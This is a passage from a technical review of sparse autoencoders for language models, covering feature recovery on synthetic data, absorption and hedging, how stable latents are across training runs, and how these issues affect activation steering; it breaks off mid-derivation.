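Two versions of this paper explain the failure differently. The abstract published in August 2026 attributes it to amortised inference, stating that the gap between a trained encoder and per-input inference "dominates all other error sources" and that FISTA improves results substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In the later text, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure to the dictionary and report that replacing the encoder doesn't close the gap.

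The difference matters for steering, because a bad encoder spoils only the removal of a concept, while a bad dictionary also spoils amplification.

Most of the later results favour the second explanation. With an SAE's dictionary, the MCC was about 0.15 to 0.4, whether the codes came from the SAE's encoder or from FISTA. The alternating method reached 0.75 to 0.95 with its own dictionary. With 5,000 concepts, the average cosine between SAE atoms and true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35, so adding such an atom would mostly move the activation in unintended directions.

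The TopK SAE with 100 concepts is an exception, because its encoder was weaker than its dictionary. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, but only about half of the latents its encoder activated were correct. With the same dictionary, FISTA reached an MCC of about 0.87, roughly twice what TopK SAEs of that size achieved with their own encoders.

Synthetic experiments by Nelson and colleagues suggest when each explanation applies. They used 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time and strengths that could be positive or negative. They trained SAEs from different random seeds and measured the overlap of their supports as the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. They also recomputed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time and readjusts all the coefficients after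 each choice.

They made three cumulative changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative coefficients, then added a penalty on overlap within small groups of atoms (the quantity R(S) from their theorem), and then replaced the one-pass encoder with one that revises its code five times. The true atoms were either independent random directions or clustered, so that some were similar to one another.

| SAE | Independent: encoder | Independent: pursuit | Independent: atom cosine | Clustered: encoder | Clustered: pursuit | Clustered: atom cosine |
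|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.606 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.633 |
| Signed codes | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 | 0.393 | 0.675 | 0.804 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| With multistep encoder | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.932 |

The encoder and pursuit columns give the overlap of supports, and the cosine columns compare matched atoms from two runs. An overlap of 0.113 means two TopK SAEs share roughly 8 of their 40 active latents, so clamping matched latents to zero would often affect different inputs in each SAE.

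Better inference hardly helped with the unstable TopK dictionaries, but with the more stable dictionaries from signed codes it nearly doubled the overlap on independent atoms. Replacing the encoder after training therefore seems to help only once the dictionary is nearly right, which would explain both the general result of Barin-Pacela and colleagues and the exception to it.

But a weak encoder can also cause a bad dictionary. Training with the multistep encoder raised the agreement between dictionaries from 0.933 to 0.999, and from 0.843 to 0.932 on clustered atoms. Replacing the encoder after training can't reveal this effect, because the dictionary is already fixed by then. So the dictionary is probably the immediate problem in most of the SAEs that Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained, but amortised inference could still be the reason the dictionary is bad.

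But a more powerful encoder isn't enough to handle new combinations. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to the encoder in their three-concept example, recovery became nearly perfect on the training combinations but stayed completely wrong on the new one, because the SAE assigned every new sample to a combination it had seen in training. Nelson and colleagues didn't test new combinations.

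Part of the improvement from signed codes comes from how Nelson and colleagues generated the data. Strengths were negative as often as positive, so an SAE with non-negative codes would need two atoms for each true one, or 8,192 in total, but theirs had 4,096. The overlap penalty made no difference on independent atoms and helped the encoder only on clustered ones. The multistep encoder's advantage disappeared on activations from Pythia-160M. It reconstructed them best, but its results agreed less between runs than those of the same SAE with a one-pass encoder.

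Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried their alternating method on real activations, using eight text-classification tasks. On Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 atoms, classifiers trained on its codes were 95.8% accurate on average, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for raw activations. On Pythia-70M, all three scores were between 92.2% and 92.4%. FISTA is practical at this size, but its advantage over raw activations is at most 0.2 percentage points. The tasks don't withhold any combinations of concepts, so they don't test for the failure that the synthetic data were designed to expose.

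### Absorption in hierarchies

The synthetic concepts used so far had no relationships beyond the withheld combinations. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the case where one feature implies another. They trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features, and it recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. They then let feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, as "labrador" implies "dog". Latent 0 kept the correct atom but stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and latent 1 learned the sum of both directions. The other two latents still recovered their features perfectly. Training therefore produced the absorption that the sparsity penalty favours in theory, even though the features were not in superposition.

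Clamping latent 0 to zero would miss a fifth of the inputs with feature 0, but adding its atom would raise only feature 0. Adding latent 1's atom raises both features equally, so using it to make a text more specific also strengthens the general feature already there.

The same pattern appears in Gemma 2 2B. One latent responds to most tokens that start with S but not to "short", although a linear probe correctly classifies "short" as starting with S. A latent for the word "short" responds instead. Its atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But this latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

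To check that this matters to the model, Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero while the model was naming the word's first letter. The model's preference for the right letter dropped far more than when they zeroed any other latent. The effect disappeared if they removed the probe's direction from the latent's atom beforehand. Using this latent to remove the word "short" would therefore also remove information about its first letter. Using the main latent to remove "starts with S" would leave "short" unchanged, whereas removing the probe's dense direction would remove the first-letter information from "short" as well as from other S words. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

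### Hedging between correlated features

Absorption requires an SAE with enough latents for both features. If there are too few, a different error occurs. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates this error with a single latent and two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂. Feature f₁ occurs in 25% of inputs, and f₂ occurs only alongside f₁, in a fifth of those inputs. The trained latent pointed along f₁ with about a quarter as much f₂ mixed in, whereas ideally it would represent f₁ alone.

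A short calculation shows why. Suppose the latent reads and writes along the same direction, proportional to f₁ + r f₂. In this setting, 20% of inputs contain f₁ alone and 5% contain both features, so the average squared reconstruction error is

error(r) = 0.30 − (0.20 + 0.05(1 + r)²) / (1 + r²)

The pure direction, r = 0, has an error of 0.050, and the error is lowest at r ≈ 0.24, where it is 0.038. Mixing in some of f₂ makes the reconstruction slightly worse when f₁ occurs alone but much better when both occur.

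The difference in means between inputs with and without f₁ would be f₁ + 0.2f₂. The SAE's atom is therefore slightly more contaminated with f₂ than this dense vector is. Amplifying f₁ with either one also raises f₂.

If f₂ is less common when f₁ is present, the latent includes a negative component of f₂, so amplifying the latent suppresses f₂. A stronger sparsity penalty helps when two features are only positively correlated, because the mixed latent would then also respond to f₂ alone, but it doesn't help with negative correlation or in the hierarchical case. When the features were independent, the latent was correct and the SAE's constant vector c absorbed some of f₂, which does no harm in steering because c cancels out of the usual editing formula.

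Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If an old atom contains part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the further training should remove that part from the old atom. They measured how far the old atoms moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present with 65,536. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption.

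### Sparsity set too low or too high

An SAE can also mix correlated features when it has a latent for every feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time. One of the five, f₀, was positively correlated with each of the others. An SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five features. When they lowered that average to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of f₀. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative.

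In a larger example with 50 features, 11 were active on average. A trained SAE limited to five active latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the same limit and the true feature directions had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the SAE is too sparse, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Better optimisation therefore can't fix the problem, and comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at this sparsity would lead researchers to reject the correct one.

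Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct, whereas making the SAE too sparse affected every latent. An SAE that started with too many active latents and gradually came down to 11 learned the right features, but one that started with too few never fully recovered.

They expect a latent for French poetry in such an SAE to contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature, because the two subjects rarely occur together. Amplifying the latent would then suppress Harry Potter and many other subjects that are rare in texts about French poetry. A difference-in-means vector from randomly chosen texts would have a similar side effect, so making an SAE sparser can make its atoms more like the dense directions they were meant to replace.

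In these simulations, the average absolute cosine between atoms was lowest at the correct sparsity, so practitioners can use this measure to choose a sparsity when they don't know the true features. On Gemma 2 2B, the sparsity chosen this way coincided with the best classification results from a few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse, which assumes that real activations, like the synthetic ones, have a correct average number of active features.

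### Larger benchmarks

The 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso combines these difficulties. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The features vary widely in frequency, are correlated, and form hierarchies up to three levels deep. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested subsets of latents to each reconstruct the activation, detected the features best of the SAEs tested, but were still far from perfect. Their average F1 score was about 0.88, where F1 combines the share of a latent's responses that are correct with the share of a feature's occurrences that it detects. Linear probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974. Clamping a latent to zero would therefore miss some inputs with the feature and change others without it, even under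 conditions that suit SAEs unusually well.

More elaborate encoders didn't help here. A matching pursuit SAE picks one atom at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before picking the next. As the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, this SAE explained more of the variance but recovered fewer of the features. Nelson and colleagues found the opposite with their multistep encoder, but their SAEs had one latent for every true feature. When there are four times as many features as latents, a flexible encoder can fit what remains with combinations of wrong atoms. This may also be why Nelson and colleagues' multistep encoder reconstructed Pythia's activations better without agreeing more between runs.

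The ranking of SAE types also depends on the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, while all four explained about 71% of the variance. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features, so a researcher trying to steer a rare concept would probably have no correct atom to choose.

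This test is harsh because it has 32 features per dimension and, by the threshold that Barin-Pacela and colleagues observed, only about half the dimensions FISTA would need to recover the codes. It still shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. When the features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about as much of the variance as the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet is known to explain, but almost none of their atoms were correct.

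Known features also let researchers test the measures they use to evaluate SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench with three damaged ones, whose weights are random or shuffled, and with a perfect one built from the true directions and strengths. A sound measure should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last. Reconstruction error would fail such a test whenever the sparsity is set too low, because an SAE with mixed atoms then scores better than one with the true directions.

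## Retraining experiments: which learned latents recur

Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses, so researchers can't compare an SAE's atoms with the true features as they do with synthetic data. But they can retrain the SAE from a different random initialisation and see which latents recur. A latent that doesn't recur may be a mistake, a correct latent that the second run had no room for, or one of several equally good descriptions of the same activations, and these are very different problems for someone who wants to edit it.

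### Comparing two runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed for the initial weights.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoder vectors. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this definition, 42% of latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, 30% were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents.

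A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the closest to a given atom would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. But 0.7 is a loose standard for steering. If two atoms barely meet it, adding one moves the activation 0.7 units along the other and 0.71 units perpendicular to it. The cosines formed a high group and a low group, so most shared latents probably match more closely than that threshold requires.

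Some unshared latents are interpretable. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well the description predicts where the latent is active. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated. A researcher who wanted to steer this property would have found a latent for it in one run but probably not in the other.

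Training more SAEs recovers some of the missing latents, but slowly. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to the decline in this share as runs were added, and the fit was much better when they let the curve level off above zero.

### Reappearance rates over many runs

Comparing two runs shows only whether a latent recurred once, so estimating how likely it is to recur takes more runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they measured its reappearance rate, which is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own.

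The average recurrence rate was about 75%, but few latents were close to the average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its recurrence rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. They report that 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable in one comparison, and 45% and 8% in another with the same settings.

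In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. With 64 active latents, 64% were stable, compared with 56% at 128 active latents and only 3.4% at 256.

### Why the figures differ

The results differ partly because the studies count different things. The 75% on GPT-2 and the 42% on Pythia-160M are averages over pairs of runs, whereas the other percentages include only latents that matched in several runs at once. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match, which can only lower the share. Allowing several latents to have the same partner makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one pairing, the set of matched latents hardly changed,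 and Paulo and Belrose found much the same.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is achievable and report a score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This score is the average cosine between paired atoms, not the share of latents above a threshold. The SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained with 64 active latents had a similar average best-match cosine of 0.79, but only 64% of their latents were stable by the threshold measure.

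The number of active latents also matters, and all three retraining studies found that stability falls as it rises. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
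| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Among TopK SAEs, those that reconstruct better are less stable. Stability also depends on the type of SAE, even when reconstruction is equal. The JumpReLU SAE in the last row explains as much variance as the TopK SAE above it but has a third as many unstable latents. ReLU SAEs are the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found. However, in a small synthetic test by Song and colleagues, TopK recovered the true atoms far better than ReLU (0.97 against 0.63). That test used 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and gave the TopK SAE the correct number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real model.

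The collapse at 256 active latents in the study by Lim and colleagues is roughly what compressed sensing would predict. With 8,192 atoms, K of them active, and all constants set to one, the required number of dimensions is

- K = 64: 64 × ln(128) ≈ 310
- K = 128: 128 × ln(64) ≈ 530
- K = 256: 256 × ln(32) ≈ 890

Pythia-70M has only 512 dimensions, so 256 active atoms is a lot, although the exact crossing point means little because the true constants are unknown. Training also went badly in this setting, since 69% of the latents never fired. Lim and colleagues point out that only about 16% of the remaining latents were stable, so dead latents don't account for the whole drop. But the live latents came from the same failed training, so excluding the dead ones doesn't correct for that failure.

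Dictionary size has a less regular effect. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. In the Gemma 2 2B layers they tested, the unstable share stayed below 5% at every size, while the stable share fell. A single figure, such as the 30% for Llama 3 8B, is therefore weak evidence about another model or even another layer.

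### How much unstable latents matter to the model

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how removing stable and unstable latents affects the model. They set randomly chosen latents to zero, decoded the remaining code and ran the model on the result. Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, removing unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction and only slightly worsened the model's next-word predictions, while removing stable ones did much more damage.

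Given these frequencies, only two or three of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable. Unstable latents also tend to respond to the spelling of words. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written descriptions of 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one responds to expressions of purpose such as "so as to". Most concepts that people want to steer are closer to those of stable latents.

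Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, reach a similar result with a different method. They weight each latent by its average squared activation, then move the weight of one SAE onto the latents of another, keeping it as far as possible on latents that fire on the same tokens. On GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a small model trained on children's stories, the weakest latents, which together held 10% of the total weight, accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement between runs. The strongest latents, which held half of the weight, still accounted for 16% to 29%, so the disagreement is not confined to weak latents.

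These results are reassuring for removing concepts, because clamping an unstable latent to zero usually changes little, but they don't cover amplification. People steer by setting a latent to many times its normal strength, and adding a large multiple of an unstable latent's vector may change the output as much as adding any other vector of that length.

### More features than one run can hold

If a model has far more features than an SAE has latents, each training run has to leave some out, and different runs may leave out different ones. Peng and colleagues turn this idea into a testable theory. A nearly optimal but undersized SAE recovers the most common features, so these should recur in every run, while the runs should differ in which rare features they recover.

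The theory was tested on two text-embedding models by comparing SAEs of different sizes. More common latents were more likely to have a match in every larger SAE. Larger SAEs had roughly as many general latents as smaller ones, and a longer tail of specific latents. On this reading, the latents that vary from run to run should mostly come from that tail.

When the training text came from different collections, between 26% and 59% of atoms still had matches across collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components, which depend heavily on the data.

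Other evidence fits less well with rarity as the main cause of instability. Lim and colleagues found that a latent's firing frequency only weakly predicts its stability. Given one stable and one unstable latent, frequency alone ranks the two correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their best single predictor, the average cosine similarity between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, ranks them correctly 82% of the time. Paulo and Belrose also found many unshared latents that fire more often than shared ones.

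Instability does not harm an edit if incomplete sampling causes it. A latent that appears in one run but not the next can still be correct, though the researcher may have to train a larger SAE, or several, to find it.

### Different bases for the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues favour another explanation for many unstable latents: the runs may find the same region of activation space and differ only in which directions they use within it. A set of directions that captures most of the unstable atoms in one run captures those in another run almost as well. The unstable atoms also occupy fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones. Their effective rank, which counts dimensions according to how evenly the atoms use them, is about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for stable atoms.

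To see whether this could produce instability, they built a synthetic dictionary in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK SAEs on the data from several seeds. The ordinary features came back in nearly every run with almost the correct direction. The features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the runs agreed on the plane itself more than expected by chance. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to produce every point in it, so the data do little to favor the true directions over others.

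GPT-2 differs greatly from this example. The synthetic plane has 20 features in two dimensions, whereas GPT-2 has well over a thousand unstable atoms, which fill 450 to 500 dimensions by effective rank. Only two or three of them are active at a time, and sparse codes in a space that large could be unique. The explanation may still hold if the 450 dimensions consist of many small groups of latents that compete with each other, but measuring the region as a whole can't show whether they do.

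Lim and colleagues raise a different objection. If a second SAE had many atoms in the same small subspace, one of them would pass the 0.7 threshold by accident, and the latent would count as stable. In a plane, four evenly spaced atoms are enough to match every direction. So they checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens, and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with near zero for the second-best match. This shows that the matches are genuine, but the check doesn't cover latents without a match. In ten or more dimensions, accidental matches would be rare anyway, and differences in basis between SAEs would appear as instability, as Gerasimov and colleagues suppose.

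Lim and colleagues also found that atoms in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable, in both GPT-2 and Pythia. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. Perhaps models use many related features for important topics, which every run has to represent accurately.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that reordering and rescaling latents are the only changes that leave an SAE exactly equivalent. Other changes can preserve it only approximately, and they apply to groups of latents that are active together. The paper predicts that initialisation and regularisation determine whether runs agree on individual directions within such a group, and suggests testing this by training with and without weight decay.

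For steering, this kind of instability is more serious than a missing latent. In this case the atom is an arbitrary direction within the subspace, so amplifying it strengthens a mixture of features that would differ in another run, and clamping it to zero removes only part of any one feature. Projecting out the entire subspace would be reproducible, but it would change most activations, much like removing a dense direction.

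### Training length

Short training makes SAEs look less stable than they could be. In Lim and colleagues' experiments with 64 active latents, among the latents that were either clearly stable or clearly unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after a billion. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap grows with training.

But training doesn't remove the instability completely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, ten times their usual amount, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8% while the stable share was still rising slowly. Undertraining is therefore a good explanation for latents that recur in only some runs, but not for those that almost never recur. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the loss function's many local optima, arguing that longer training only brings each run closer to the optimum it was already approaching.

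### Is there a single correct dictionary?

All of these explanations assume that the model has one true set of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt this because the latents also change with the size of the dictionary. They inserted latents from larger GPT-2 SAEs into smaller ones, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents improved the reconstruction because they added information that the smaller SAE lacked entirely. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented, and these worked only as replacements for existing latents.

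Some of the replacements resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once. Training for sparsity can cause this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can be sparser by giving each of the nine combinations its own latent, so that only one is active, but it then has no latent for "blue".

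Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. It broke many atoms into parts with clear meanings, which resembled the latents of smaller SAEs. The atom for "Einstein" was approximately a sum of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. If the decomposition is right, adding the "Einstein" atom also makes a text more German and more scientific. Whether that is a side effect depends on what the researcher intended.

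Peng and colleagues found much more continuity between sizes. About 70% of the atoms in an SAE with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. A latent for words that start with "a" deteriorated as the SAE grew, as if it had split into more specific latents, and then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest. Splitting may therefore result partly from too strict a limit on active latents. However, in the other studies, a looser limit made latents less reproducible between seeds.

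Leask and colleagues build large-dictionary atoms out of small-dictionary ones, and Peng and colleagues do the opposite. In one of Peng and colleagues' small SAEs, a latent for "transform" responded to mathematics, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and they express its atom as a sum of separate atoms from the largest SAE. Both decompositions can be accurate at once, because each expresses one set of vectors in terms of another, so neither can show which set is more basic.

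Some concepts may have no single basic set of directions. According to a summary by Gerasimov and colleagues, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a concept with several dimensions can have many valid SAE bases, so different seeds should be expected to give different latents. For example, if a model arranges colours in a circle, one run might place its atoms at red, green and blue, and another at orange, turquoise and violet, and both could reconstruct the activations equally well. Making a text greener would then take one latent from the first run but a combination of two from the second. Adding more and more of either atom would also move the activation off the circle, to a point that corresponds to no colour.

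Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. This is sensible advice for steering, but it requires testing the edits, because the SAE's training objective doesn't determine which size is best for steering.

### Reproducible atoms with unstable codes

Most retraining studies compare atoms, but the effect of clamping a latent also depends on when it is active. Nelson and colleagues measured both on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time. After matching, atoms from two TopK runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.813. Their supports had an overlap of only 0.398, so roughly 23 of the 40 active latents had an active partner in the other run. As on the synthetic data, clamping matched latents to zero would often affect different tokens in the two SAEs.

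Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two kinds of similarity can come apart completely. Two latents can have identical atoms and never fire on the same input, or fire identically with perpendicular atoms, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. They also derive how similar the effects of removing two latents are. If the model's output changes linearly with the activation, with a constant Jacobian J, then

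similarity of effects = (similarity of activity) × (cosine between Jdⱼ and Jdₖ)

where dⱼ and dₖ are the two atoms. The first factor measures how far the latents are active on the same inputs and at the same strengths, and it can't exceed 1. For removal, matching atoms are therefore not enough. Adding a fixed amount of each atom involves only the second factor, so unstable codes do no harm there. But the formula also shows why a cosine between atoms can mislead, since J may turn perpendicular atoms into the same change of output or similar atoms into different ones.

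A latent from one run can also match only part of a broader latent from another. In one small SAE, Suvorikova and colleagues found a latent whose strongest tokens were "mom", "dad" and "my". When they compared runs on texts about families, nearly 99% of this latent's weight was matched to a latent from another run with the same top tokens, but the match accounted for only 55% of the second latent's weight. Clamping the second latent would probably remove more than clamping the first, although their descriptions could be identical.

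### Proposed remedies

Nelson and colleagues tried to stabilise both atoms and codes with the changes that had worked on their synthetic data. On Pythia-160M, allowing negative coefficients raised the atom cosine from 0.813 to 0.873 and the overlap of supports from 0.398 to 0.631, or about 31 of 40 active latents. Adding their penalty on overlapping atoms, which completes the "identifiable" SAE, lowered these figures to 0.858 and 0.526. But the penalty raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472 when they computed the codes with matching pursuit instead of the SAE's encoder. So it seems to have made the dictionary better suited to sparse coding, but the trained encoder didn't benefit.

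The more stable SAEs were not clearly better for editing. One of the tests in SAEBench, a collection of SAE benchmarks, sets latents to zero and measures whether this affects only the intended concept. The SAE with negative coefficients, the most stable of the four, scored lowest at 0.031, while the other three scored 0.043 or 0.044.

Wang and colleagues developed ordered SAEs, which train the first latent to reconstruct activations as well as possible by itself, then the first two together, and so on. This gives each latent a fixed place in the order. On artificial data with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, the ordering raised the average cosine similarity between runs from 0.572 to 0.664. On Gemma 2 2B, however, ordered SAEs were less stable on average than Matryoshka SAEs, which use a few nested groups instead of a full ordering. Only roughly the first 1,000 to 2,000 of the 4,096 latents were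 more stable. Edits that use these early latents might be more reproducible, but a specialised concept is unlikely to have a latent so early in the order.

Pooling uses several runs and leaves the training objective unchanged. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the atoms of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 atoms that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. Its latents were also slightly easier to describe (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on the SAEBench test of selective removal (0.090 against 0.107). During training, some latents drifted towards directions that recurred less often. Unstable directions therefore seem to help reconstruction a little, and keeping the dictionary stable may require stopping training early.

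Fel, Lubana and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs in 2025. These tie each atom to typical points in the data, so the learned directions can vary less between runs. The method made dictionaries for vision models more stable, but when Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations, they couldn't get competitive reconstructions and left it out of their comparison.

Some simpler changes to training also make latents recur more often. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder vector more closely to its atom and reports better agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) penalises large weights, which makes the surviving latents more reproducible and better for steering but reduces most of the others to zero.

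### When independent runs make the same mistake

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still obtained plausible automatic descriptions of the latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a randomly initialised GPT-2, many of the descriptions again scored well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. So stable latents in the trained GPT-2 probably reflect something the model learned, not just patterns in the text or the SAE's tendency to produce latents with tidy descriptions.

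Showing that latents recur across training runs is weaker than showing that they are the model's own features. The artificial data from Wang and colleagues include the true atoms, so recurrence can be compared with accuracy. Ordinary SAEs had an average cosine of 0.572 with each other but only 0.479 with the truth, so they must have shared some errors. Ordered SAEs had a cosine of 0.664 with each other and 0.814 with the truth, which is what one would expect if their remaining errors were unrelated, since 0.814² is about 0.66. The gap in stability between the two methods (0.09) therefore greatly understates the gap in accuracy (0.34).

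In real models, absorption is a likely source of shared mistakes. Training setup can also increase agreement. Lim et al. and Gerasimov et al. both gave every SAE the same data in the same order, which Lim et al. think makes latents easier to match. Sharing a seed may have a stronger effect. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its collection started from the same random seed. An earlier study used these SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

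## Controlled tests of sparsity, orthogonality and stability in real models

Two SAEs can both learn the same latent even if it is useless for steering, so comparing retrained SAEs isn't enough to show whether a better dictionary gives better edits. A more direct test is to change only one property of the dictionary and measure the effects of the edits. This is hard because a new training penalty often changes the number of working latents, the reconstruction quality and the strength of the edits together.

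### Sparse codes against small codes

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) compared autoencoders that differed only in the penalty on their codes. One penalty was the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (L1), and the other was based on their squares (L2). Both keep the coefficients small, but L1 is much better at making codes sparse. Its pull on a coefficient stays constant as the coefficient shrinks, so it drives weak ones to zero. The pull of an L2 penalty fades near zero, which leaves many coefficients small but nonzero.

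The edits change query vectors, which a transformer's attention heads use to look up information from earlier tokens. Each head has its own autoencoder, with 512 latents for 128 dimensions in Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 256 latents for 96 dimensions in Phi-3-Mini. The models write a path through a small maze, and the researchers steer them towards short paths, long paths or safe paths, which touch few walls.

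For each kind of path j, the average code of some examples serves as a prototype cⱼ. Steering then changes the current code z step by step to increase

P(target) = exp(−‖z − c_target‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − cⱼ‖²)

Non-target drift is the absolute change, from the first step to the last, in the normalised distance between z and the non-target prototypes. The L2 autoencoders produced more drift in all three models and for all three kinds of path, while both types of autoencoder approached the target about equally well. The gap was largest at the stronger of two penalty settings, where L2 produced up to 4.9 times as much drift.

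This is a well-controlled comparison of training penalties, but drift is a doubtful measure of side effects. The gradient of log P(target) works out to

2 (c_target − Σⱼ Pⱼcⱼ)

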